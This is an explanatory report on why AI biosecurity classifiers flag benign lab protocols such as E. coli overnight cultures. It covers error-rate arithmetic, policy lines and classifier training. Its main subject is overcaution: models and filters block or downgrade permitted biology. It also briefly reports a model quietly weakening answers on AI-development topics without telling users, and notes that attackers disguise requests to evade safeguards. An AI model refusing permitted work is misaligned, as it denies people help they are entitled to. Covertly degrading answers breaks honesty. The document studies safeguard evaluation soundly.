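# False positives when benign laboratory protocols are screened for biological hazards

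## What biological misuse screening does and what its errors are called

Companies that offer AI language models to the public screen users' questions and the models' answers for anything that might help someone make a biological weapon. They do much of this screening with classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to fall in a restricted category. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the text and then blocks the exchange or hands it to a weaker model. Classifiers also flag ordinary microbiology. A flag on text that the company's written policy permits is called a false positive, or false alarm.

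Suppose a student asks a model which broth, temperature and incubation time to use to grow a harmless laboratory strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* overnight, and the system blocks the request. Complaints of this kind are on record. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) appeared on June 10, a day after the AI company Anthropic released that model. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reproduced the notice that a later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, displayed when it flagged a session. The notice included a warning that the safeguards "can sometimes flag biology-research-adjacent work". The headline and the notice show that such blocks happen, but not how often.

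### What an overnight culture involves

Addgene's *Inoculating a Liquid Bacterial Culture* gives a typical version of the standard answer to the student's question. The worker dissolves salt, yeast extract and tryptone (a digested protein) in water to make LB broth, then sterilises it in an autoclave, a chamber of pressurised steam. Once the broth has cooled, the worker uses a sterile pipette tip or toothpick to add one colony, a visible spot of bacteria descended from a single cell. The colony comes from an agar plate, a dish of the same broth set to a jelly. The tube then shakes at 37°C for 12 to 18 hours, after which cloudiness shows that the bacteria have grown. If the bacteria carry a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that researchers use to move genes, the worker also adds an antibiotic that kills any bacteria without it.

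Laboratories also freeze strains in glycerol to keep them for later. *Prediction of Influence of Environmental Factors on the Toxicity of Pentachlorophenol*, a toxicity study, describes the full sequence for one *E. coli* strain: frozen stock at −80°C, medium autoclaved for 20 minutes, colonies on plates, then a broth shaken overnight. Afterwards, laboratories have to make safe everything that touched the bacteria. The Microbiology Society's *Basic Practical Microbiology* (2016), a manual for school teachers and technicians, lists the sterilisation and disposal of cultures as the last of five areas to plan for, after preparing the media, preparing the cultures, inoculation and incubation.

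Much of this work uses a family of strains known as K-12. According to Mississippi State University's *Use of E.coli Strains in Cloning*, K-12 strains have a defective outer membrane, lack the sugary coat needed to attach to the gut, and cannot make the capsule antigens required for colonisation and virulence. They cannot colonise the human intestine under normal conditions. The university asks its researchers to register work with some other common laboratory strains, such as BL-21, which have factors that could let them colonise the gut. A protocol for growing BL-21 overnight would read much like one for K-12.

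### Biosafety levels

Laboratories match their precautions to the work by means of four biosafety levels. In the United States the reference is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention produce with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It is an advisory manual, and its core principle is a risk assessment for each protocol. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a page from the US government's preparedness agency, has plain definitions:

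- Biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) is for agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults. Basic safety procedures are enough, with no special equipment.
- BSL-2 is for moderate-risk agents that can harm someone who accidentally inhales or swallows them or gets them on the skin. The laboratory needs self-closing doors, eyewash stations and a way to decontaminate waste.
- BSL-3 is for agents that may travel through the air and can kill by inhalation. Researchers work in ventilated cabinets or sealed enclosures, and air flows into the laboratory from the areas outside it.
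- BSL-4 is for agents with a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, for which no vaccine or therapy exists. Staff work in air-supplied suits or through sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone or a separate building.

Each biosafety level adds requirements to those of the level below, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). The University of Utah recommends BSL-1, the lowest level, for K-12 experiments that are exempt from the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, so the student's culture belongs at that level.

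The species name alone does not determine the biosafety level. *Guidelines for Biosafety in Teaching Laboratories* (Byrd, Maxwell and colleagues, 2019) states that large volumes, splashes and steps that throw droplets into the air all raise the risk of working with a given microbe. It restricts teaching laboratories to BSL-1 and BSL-2. These judgements are all about preventing accidental infection and release. Misuse screening deals with deliberate harm, so a company needs separate rules for it, and those rules need not follow the four levels.

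### Why developers screen

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains the company's concern. A virus released in an attack could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical obstacles to making one. The company ran controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude with its safeguards removed scored much higher and made fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet. Drafting a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory, though, and Anthropic's one small laboratory trial, with eight people and fairly basic protocols, found no sign that the model helped. Anthropic described the risk as low-probability but high-impact.

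Anthropic later reached a firmer assessment in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), judging that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help not available elsewhere. It accepted a high number of false positives at launch because misuse could be catastrophic.

### Where the screening sits

A request can fail at three points, one of which is inside the model. Developers train models to decline certain requests by fine-tuning them on example conversations, some of which contain refusals, and then using reinforcement learning to favour the kind of answer that human raters prefer. When a model trained this way declines a request, this is called a model refusal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, classes this training as "behavioral alignment" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) and puts classifiers in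 a separate group, detection and intervention.

The classifiers form a provider filter, which the company runs around the model and which can block a request regardless of what the model would have written. One check covers the request and can act before the model writes anything, and another covers the answer and can stop it mid-sentence. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller automated AI systems, trained on data that it develops from a constitution, the written rules for what to flag and what to allow.

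According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, input checks cover everything the model takes in, including the typed question, files, web search results and its stored memory of the user. If the student attaches the course handbook, a page on some other experiment could set off the filter.

The layers are easy to confuse from outside. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's launch guide for software developers, explains that a classifier block and a model refusal both return the stop reason "refusal". An accompanying field distinguishes them and can name the classifier that fired. At launch, the category "bio" covered laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, a description broad enough to include an overnight culture.

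Over-refusal is the broader term for declining or blocking requests that should be answered, whichever layer is responsible. Fixing it requires knowing which layer that was, because retraining a filter doesn't change the model's own tendency to decline.

### What the user sees

When a model refuses a request, the user gets an ordinary reply in which the model declines. A provider filter can instead block the message and return an error, as it did on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* acknowledges that the filters may sometimes flag legitimate queries.

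Anthropic's newer models mostly use a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When the biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system reruns it on Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Software that calls the model directly receives only the stop reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and also falls back to Opus 5, while Opus 5 does not fall back to another model for biology questions.

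A fallback reduces the harm of a false positive, but the classifier has still flagged a benign request. The student will probably get a good culture protocol from Opus 5, but a researcher with a harder question would notice the weaker model. A false positive can also cost the user money. At launch, Anthropic did not bill for the input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By September 2026 it did bill for such blocks in biology, which it said was to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The company added that biology was by then among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but it did not give the rates.

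The notice matters for counting errors because users can report a false positive that they can see, while a silent one looks like a poor answer. Fortune (2026) contrasted the open redirection of biology requests on Fable 5 with its handling of requests about cutting-edge AI development, where the model would weaken its answers without telling the user.

### Naming and counting the errors

A "positive" is a text that the classifier flagged, and a "negative" is one that it let through. Either is "true" if the classifier was right under the written policy and "false" if it was wrong, so every count below depends on what that policy prohibits. A benign example is a text that the policy permits.

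In a hypothetical test of 1,000 benign protocols and 100 restricted requests, a classifier flags 20 of the benign protocols and misses 10 of the restricted requests.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign protocols | 20 false positives | 980 true negatives | 1,000 |
| Restricted requests | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of benign examples that the screen flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of restricted examples that it misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. A false negative is also called a missed hazard. Moving the threshold generally lowers one rate and raises the other.

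Precision is the share of flagged texts that are restricted. Here the classifier flagged 110 texts and 90 were restricted, so precision is 90 / 110, or about 82%. The other 18% of flags were mistakes. People often confuse that 18% with the false positive rate because both count the same 20 errors, but the false positive rate divides them by the number of benign texts and is only 2%.

Unlike the two error rates, precision also depends on the share of restricted requests among the texts screened. If the same classifier screens 100,000 benign protocols and the same 100 restricted requests, its 2% false positive rate means it flags 2,000 benign protocols. It still catches 90 restricted requests, so its precision is 90 / 2,090, or about 4%. If restricted requests are rare in real traffic, as seems likely, most flags can be false alarms even when the false positive rate is small.

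Stacking filters reduces missed hazards but adds false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum recommends several imperfect safeguards whose failures are unrelated, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of restricted requests and wrongly stop 2% of benign ones, independently of one another. Only 0.1% of restricted requests would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but nearly 6% of benign requests would be stopped by at least one (1 − 0.98³). Real layers probably share some blind spots, which would make both effects smaller without reversing them. The Forum's brief lists a high rate of false positives, with legitimate scientific queries blocked, among the limitations of automated monitoring.

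A collection of benign culture protocols, however large, gives only the false positive rate, and a classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on such a collection. Measuring the false negative rate requires restricted examples, and measuring precision requires both kinds in the proportions the classifier actually receives.

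## Where the line between permitted and restricted biology is drawn

A flag counts as an error only against a written rule, so a flag on a culture protocol can be wrong under one rule and correct under a stricter one. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models handle biological research tasks, many of them dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate research and harm. They write that the acceptable level of dual-use risk "is not fixed by nature", and they would not hold a consumer assistant open to anyone to the same standard as a platform for verified life scientists. Their test includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published papers, but they do not claim that an ideal model would accept all of them.

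Anthropic's line moved a long way between 2025 and 2026. In TIME's 2025 article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, co-founder Jared Kaplan said, "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious." A year later, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. That approach could block a student's question about LB broth that the 2025 approach might have allowed.

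### BioTIER's three sets

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, is a detailed proposal for where to draw the line. It sorts 542 test prompts into three sets by their potential for misuse and their value to science. The name of the middle set includes the abbreviation DURC, for "dual-use research of concern".

| Set | Prompts | Content | Proposed access |
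|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow band of the highest-risk topics, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens | Leave out of training data and refuse to everyone, except specially vetted people who test the safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Refuse to the public, answer for verified scientists under institutional oversight |
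| Related Biology | 144 | Benign biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | Always answer |

Prompts about pathogens and toxins on official control lists carry an extra tag, so a developer can keep blocking them even for verified scientists. Parts of the Biomedical DURC set would look routine to a virologist, such as standard ways of measuring how much virus a sample contains and templates for laboratory biosafety documents.

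Related Biology has 24 themes of six prompts each. Fourteen are plainly benign. They include the microbiology of organisms that do not cause disease, and core molecular methods such as PCR (which copies DNA), cloning, sequencing and gel electrophoresis. Others cover immunology, biochemistry, cell biology and biomanufacturing. Marshall and colleagues label the other ten "close-to-boundary". These contain high-level or commonly known questions about risky subjects, such as the structure of viruses, how vaccines work, how epidemiologists model an outbreak, what the biosafety levels require, and the diplomatic history of biological weapons.

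The student's overnight culture belongs with the non-pathogenic microbes or the molecular methods, and its practical detail doesn't disqualify it. In one of the molecular methods prompts, a researcher keeps recovering no DNA from an experiment, has already tried several fixes, and asks what is wrong. Under SecureBio's policy, a model should help the researcher.

### How experts agreed on the labels

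Fifteen specialists with PhDs in virology, microbiology, biosecurity or a related field wrote the prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the benchmark only if the reviewers reached consensus. The team then used language models to look for gaps in coverage, wrote more prompts to fill them, and reviewed them the same way. SecureBio had developed the underlying categories with outside partners, including the research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark, though Marshall and colleagues state that no funder had a role in the categories or the prompts.

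They also acknowledge that the labels involve subjective judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and that some edge cases may remain. Because prompts were included only if there was consensus on them, the benchmark probably contains fewer disputed cases than a company sees in real traffic.

OpenAI ran into the same disagreement when it wrote rules for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could use websites on a user's behalf. In the product's system card, a published safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that experts do not fully agree about dual-use technologies and that its policy may conflict with some of their assessments. It set the policy conservatively and considered over-refusal of benign questions the more likely error.

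The wording of such a rule can leave an ordinary protocol in doubt. OpenAI's system card describes three main categories:

- *Biological weaponization* is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- *High risk dual use biology* is any "meaningfully uplifting" help with designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI notes that this can include work on vaccines and medicines.
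- *Low risk dual use biology* is general explanation that would not directly equip someone to do laboratory experiments.

An overnight culture does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The protocol equips someone to do an experiment, so it is more than a general explanation. *E. coli* also replicates itself, so growing it literally counts as propagation. The phrase "meaningfully uplifting" keeps the protocol out of the high-risk category, but whoever applies the rule, human or machine, has to judge what that phrase covers.

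### The safety margin

In August 2026, Anthropic explained where it draws the line with a diagram that runs from clearly benign content, through a safety margin and dual-use content, to clearly harmful content. The classifier's boundary falls between the clearly benign content and the safety margin. Content in the margin is very likely benign, but Anthropic blocks it because it is so close to dual-use content. The margin was very wide when Fable 5 launched, and the August revision narrowed it.

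A margin of this kind protects against classifier errors. If the boundary lay exactly where dual-use content begins, every small error toward permissiveness would let some of that content through. With a margin, many of those errors let through harmless questions instead.

Anthropic gives two medical examples of dual-use research. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In both cases the worrying step is part of the beneficial work, so a rule cannot forbid the step and still permit the work. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad" and warns that a large fraction of dual-use questions in fields such as virology, toxicology and drug design will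 fall back to another model. As of September 2026, the page advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

The safety margin conflicts with BioTIER's policy. The close-to-boundary themes consist of harmless questions near dangerous subjects, and SecureBio wants models to answer all of them. A block on such a question could count as an error in BioTIER and as intended behaviour at Anthropic. The difference matters in practice because SecureBio reports in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that most of the benign prompts that cautious models refused were of this kind.

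### Three kinds of block that users call a false positive

To a user whose harmless request fails, every block looks like a false positive. The cause may be any of the following:

- *A mistake against the rule.* The developer meant the text to pass and the classifier flagged it. Better training data or a clearer rule should help.
- *A deliberate block inside the safety margin.* The developer expects such text to be benign and blocks it as a precaution. The classifier is working as designed, and fewer blocks would require either a more discerning classifier or a greater tolerance for missed hazards.
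- *An intended block on dual-use work.* The rule withholds this content from the general public, however respectable the person asking. More accurate classification will not help. The developer would have to change the rule or make exceptions for verified users.

Strictly, a false positive is a flag on content outside the rule's scope. Anthropic's August announcement gives this definition but also applies the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin.

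Counting marginal questions as benign can change a reported false positive rate many times over. If a classifier flags 5 of 900 clearly benign questions and 95 of 100 harmless but marginal ones, its false positive rate is about 0.6% without the marginal questions and 10% with them. Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. They want companies to report false positive rates on benign prompts, and safeguard performance by category of biological risk, against shared benchmarks. A shared set of prompts would at least give every company the same definition of benign.

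BioTIER's policy is to answer a request about culturing *E. coli* at school. Anthropic intended its August revision to let educational questions through, so blocking this request today would be a mistake under the revised rule. The same block was deliberate in June 2026, when Fable 5 was blocking nearly all biology requests.

A hospital technician has grown bacteria from a patient's wound and needs to know whether they are *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infection, or a usually harmless relative that lives on skin. BioTIER puts the principles of diagnostic testing in Related Biology, but its Biomedical DURC set includes isolating pathogens from environmental samples and prompts about staphylococcal toxins, so much of the technician's vocabulary also occurs in restricted text. Anthropic promised healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks after August, which suggests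 that the request should pass. If it doesn't, the technician would see the same switch of model whether the cause was a mistake or the safety margin.

Vaccine research that needs live pathogen is dual-use under all three schemes. OpenAI mentions vaccines in its high-risk category, Anthropic uses live vaccines as an example of the problem, and BioTIER would put most of the methods under Biomedical DURC, which is open only to verified scientists. A classifier that blocks this work is applying the rule as intended, though the researchers may well argue that the rule hinders medicine too much. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some people doing beneficial research.

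### Whether text can reveal intent

A vaccine team and an attacker could send the same request. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that most high-risk biology questions are ambiguous in this way. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Wording can also mislead. The routine tasks that Wintermute and colleagues took from published papers are full of alarming terms such as "pathogen", while their fictional hazardous tasks read like normal laboratory work. Knowing who is asking would help only partly, because intent is harder to verify than identity, as Marshall and colleagues point out. If the line depends on a person's intent, a classifier that sees only text cannot draw it reliably.

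OpenAI judges the answer rather than the person asking. Under the policy in its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the model gives the public high-level insight on dual-use questions but withholds step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. The underlying test, which Yuan and colleagues call "meaningful facilitation", is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model still refuses anyone who announces a plan to hurt people, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

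Yuan and colleagues built this test into the training of the model itself. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns a reward

*r = h × s*,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so it earns little. An answer that explains the general principles and leaves out the dangerous specifics can earn more than either.

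"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions" compares safe-completion training with the older kind, which rewarded a model for refusing or complying correctly, on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only appeared risky. With the rest of the training held constant, the new method was as safe as the old one, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The mistakes also seem to have become less serious. Among the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, 14.7% posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3, although the two models also differ in other ways.

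Leaving out the details does not always make an answer safe. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put dual-use prompts to 20 models and had another language model grade the answers. The grader rated 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. The prompts covered fraud, harassment and hacking as well as hazardous substances, so the figures for biology alone may differ. Models may also have given more high-level answers to the riskier prompts, which would make those answers look worse than they are.

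A rule against actionable detail also hinders benign work, because a protocol is useless without specifics. A student growing bacteria needs the exact temperature and incubation time, not just an overview of bacterial growth. A ban on step-by-step instructions across all of biology would block every culture protocol in the teaching manuals. The rule therefore has to allow full instructions for harmless organisms and routine methods, but only general explanation where the organism or technique is dangerous. The classifier then has to determine from the text whether the organism or technique is dangerous.

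## Why an ordinary culture protocol can be flagged

A protocol for growing a harmless strain uses most of the same words as one for growing a dangerous microbe. The only difference may be the organism's name, which is sometimes missing because people who have just been discussing a strain don't repeat its name in every message. A screen therefore relies on features that were associated with danger in its developers' examples, and many of those features also appear in ordinary laboratory work.

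Two screening designs have been published in enough detail to trace their errors. One combines a keyword list with a small classifier, and its developers used it to clean training data. The other is a classifier trained on text that a language model was prompted to write. Anthropic runs this kind of classifier on live conversations.

### What a keyword list catches

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to build a language model that had never learned the biology closest to weapons work. They removed documents before training because anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it and undo its refusals. As a stand-in for that biology, they targeted what they call proxy knowledge, which is published research, much of it virology, that relates to biological threats but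 is fairly harmless itself.

The term list was built from two collections of scientific papers that experts had already sorted: 24,453 on proxy topics and 66,360 on general biology. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms that rarely appear in everyday text from 15,231 of the proxy papers. The same model then judged whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. To stay on the list, a term also needed at least 40% of its occurrences to be in proxy papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

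The 40% requirement is loose, since a term could stay on the list even if most of its uses were in benign papers. A random sample of 100 terms contains many virus names, as expected. It also contains the word "bioinformatics" and the names of a commercial kit for extracting DNA from blood and tissue, a standard medium for growing animal cells, and two enzymes: Taq DNA polymerase, which is used in PCR, and T4 DNA ligase, which joins pieces of DNA. Molecular biologists of all kinds use these reagents, not only virologists.

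A document with two or more listed terms goes to the second stage, and the rest stay in the training data unchecked. A student's notes on copying a gene with Taq polymerase and joining it into a plasmid with T4 ligase contain two listed terms, so the filter would escalate them. The filter escalated 8.4% of the web pages in the main training set and 9.4% of the documents in a smaller, more scientific set used for the last phase of training.

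In a test on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the proxy texts, with a precision of 58%. Together with the reported accuracy of 69%, these figures imply that the list flagged slightly more than half of the benign documents, most of which were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them. Only about one web page in twelve contains two listed terms, but such pairs are common in biology.

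Precision fell to 44% when the team added web pages to the test. The drop is less serious than it looks because the team took those pages from documents the list had already flagged, so every benign page would count as a false positive.

### What the second classifier decides

The team added the second stage to reduce false positives. It is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, and it scores each escalated document between 0 and 1. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, about a third of them proxy material. Because almost all the expert-sorted examples were scientific papers, the team had a model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. They also added nearly 60,000 web pages that Llama had labelled.

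Several choices made this classifier more likely to cause a document's removal. In the version of their paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues print part of the labelling instructions, which told Llama to count borderline texts as proxy material and to favour that label for technical texts about COVID. Longer documents also had more chances to be removed. The classifier takes in at most 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so the filter cut longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

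The threshold was only 0.0105, so the filter would remove a document that scored 0.02, which nominally means a 98% chance of being benign. At this setting, the two stages together removed about 5% of the more scientific set. A version with a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%.

O'Brien and colleagues judged it too hard to label enough of the actual training data to measure the filter's accuracy on it, so they looked at a small random sample of the documents it had removed. The sample included a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that COVID cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. They concluded that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates" and named discussion of the pandemic as a common source. The labelling instructions on COVID may have contributed to these errors.

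### What a false positive costs in training data

Each false positive from this filter removes one benign document from a training set of about 410 million. The average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 56.1% without filtering to 55.5% with the keyword list alone, the strictest version. This small loss made over-filtering acceptable, and the team did it on purpose. In a live service, the same error blocks somebody's question, and a screen that flagged half of general biology would be useless to biologists.

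Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran a similar experiment, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter covered chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as biological ones. They compared several ways of scoring documents, including a keyword method that measured the density of names from a list of dangerous items, a small model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and a much larger model given the written rules to apply.

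The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had a language model write some. The model produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version without safety training produced the harmful ones by answering questions about weapons-related science. The team scored the classifiers with F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of harmful documents caught and has a maximum of 1. The large model scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned one scored 0.94.

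The ranking changed when the team filtered real training data and trained new models on what was left. The small classifier worked well alone. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would give 25%), with no significant loss in other abilities. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents containing them. The filter failed when the large model was added as a second check. The model trained on that data did slightly better on weapons-related questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

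The large model did very well on synthetic documents, but Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from them. A good score on invented laboratory text is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will treat a real protocol. They also found that when a filter was too aggressive, the main loss was in chemistry and biology. False alarms are most likely in the benign subjects closest to the restricted ones, and microbiology is among the closest.

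### Training a classifier on a constitution

The small classifier in that experiment came from a method that Anthropic had developed for screening conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using rules about chemical weapons as their published example. The steps are as follows:

1. The team writes a constitution in plain language. Harmful rules list restricted topics, such as acquiring or purifying certain controlled chemicals. Harmless rules list topics that should pass, such as school laboratory protocols, chemical safety and the fermentation of food.
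2. A language model without safety training writes questions under each rule and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The team multiplies these texts by translating and paraphrasing them, and by adding disguises that attackers are known to use.
4. It adds a pool of benign questions and answers that do not come from the constitution. Outside contractors supplied this material, so the pool contains no users' conversations.
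5. It fine-tunes two language models on the labelled mixture, an input classifier and an output classifier.

Some of the harmless rules use the same vocabulary as the harmful ones. The harmful rules cover purification, scaling up production and access to laboratories, while the harmless rules include purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and getting into a college laboratory. The same words appear in the training data under both labels, so the classifier has to distinguish the texts some other way. A biology constitution could likewise include harmless rules about growing, freezing and shipping harmless microbes.

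The choice of starting model also affects what the classifier flags. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built on a plain pretrained model did better than classifiers built on the same model after safety training. They think safety training leaves a model with a definition of harm broader than the constitution's. For example, such a model might treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, although the constitution restricts only chemical weapons. A classifier built on a model that already tends to treat microbiology as dangerous could have the same problem.

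### What the benign pool teaches

A classifier learns to recognize restricted text only by comparing it with the benign text in its training data. If the benign examples are mostly recipes, essays and computer code, the classifier will treat any laboratory language as suspicious.

Suppose the word "culture" appears in 90% of the restricted texts in a training set but only 2% of the benign texts. It is then 45 times as common in restricted texts (90 / 2), which makes it look like strong evidence that a text is restricted. Now suppose the developers leave the restricted texts unchanged but add enough real microbiology to the benign texts for the word to appear in 60% of them. The ratio falls to 1.5 (90 / 60), and the word provides almost no evidence.

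A protocol contains many such words, and their effects multiply. The table assumes that one text in 1,000 is restricted, and that "incubate" and "inoculate" have the same frequencies as "culture" and occur independently of it. All the numbers are invented.

| | Little microbiology in the benign pool | Plenty of microbiology in the benign pool |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted texts with the word | 90% | 90% |
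| Benign texts with the word | 2% | 60% |
| Ratio | 45 | 1.5 |
| Chance that a text is restricted, given one such word | 4.3% | 0.15% |
| Chance that a text is restricted, given three such words | 98.9% | 0.34% |

With the first pool, three ordinary words are enough to make an overnight culture look almost certainly restricted. Real words do not occur independently, so the first column exaggerates the effect. Modern classifiers do more than count words and can use context to tell a yoghurt culture from a virus culture, but they have to learn to do this from either the benign pool or the underlying model's earlier training.

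In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources of knowledge by comparing two small classifiers trained on the same 600 prompts, half of them requests to design toxins and half requests to design benign proteins. One classifier started from a model pretrained on biomedical papers, and the other from a similar model without that background. On a test set of 300 benign protein requests, the biomedical classifier blocked only 1.0% and the other only 0.7%.

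The team then placed each classifier in front of several language models during a biology exam. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.0% with no filter, 93.2% behind the biomedical classifier, and 55.5% behind the other classifier. If the blocked questions were about as hard as the rest, the other classifier blocked roughly two in five exam questions. Its training data included benign protein requests but no ordinary biology questions, and without biomedical pretraining it had little other basis for recognizing those questions as benign. The test on benign protein requests did not reveal the problem because those requests resembled the ones in the classifier's training data.

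### Tests of the harmless rules

To measure how much the harmless rules contribute, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the synthetic text generated from those rules, but kept the general pool of benign questions and answers. Including the synthetic text improved robustness, the ability to block attempts to extract restricted information, by over 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful requests by allowing a lower threshold. The team sets the threshold to keep false positives below a fixed limit. If a classifier gives benign chemistry high scores, the threshold has to be high to stay within that limit, and more restricted text gets through. If the team had left the threshold unchanged, the same weakness would presumably have caused false alarms instead.

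In a second test, the team divided the rules for permitted content into three groups: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry (such as computer hacking, which the classifiers were supposed to allow). They removed each group in turn and retrained the classifiers. Every removal made performance worse, especially for the classifier that checks answers, and no group was the most important for both classifiers. Training therefore needs more than benign examples close to the restricted subject, because a classifier also has to learn that its restricted category is narrower than harm in general.

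In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives with a feedback loop. They looked for harmless categories that one version of the classifier tended to block, added them to the constitution, and used the updated constitution to train the next version. For culture protocols, this would mean writing a rule that explicitly permits routine work with non-pathogenic strains and generating many examples of such work.

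Adding benign training examples can backfire if they are too similar to harmful ones. A classifier trained on nearly identical texts with opposite labels cannot fit both, and tends to give all similar texts a middling score. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to generate attack prompts for training, along with benign counterparts. In preliminary experiments, some of the supposedly benign prompts were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier, so the team left this material out of the later classifiers. They mention this as practical advice and give no figure for the size of the effect.

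The most useful benign examples therefore use much the same vocabulary as restricted text but are clearly permitted by the rules. A protocol for an overnight culture of K-12 *E. coli* meets both conditions. A request from a vaccine team that needs to grow live pathogen meets only the first, and two reviewers might well label it differently. Adding thousands of such requests to the benign pool could make the line between permitted and restricted text less clear, which is the opposite of what the developers wanted.

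Some errors remain even with good examples, because the classifier is a fairly small model classifying technical text. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifier flagged difficult chemistry questions far more often than easy ones, and that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes.

### Scoring an answer token by token

In the 2025 system, the input classifier receives the whole request inside a template that describes the task, and classifies it once. The output classifier has to act while the model is still writing, so it produces a new score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold.

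Each score estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₜ are the scores after each token up to position *t*, the result depends on the highest one so far:

*m*ₜ = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₜ).

This running maximum never falls. If an answer about *E. coli* starts with the strains that cause food poisoning and only then explains that K-12 is harmless, the score may pass the threshold before the explanation appears, and the system will cut off the rest of the answer.

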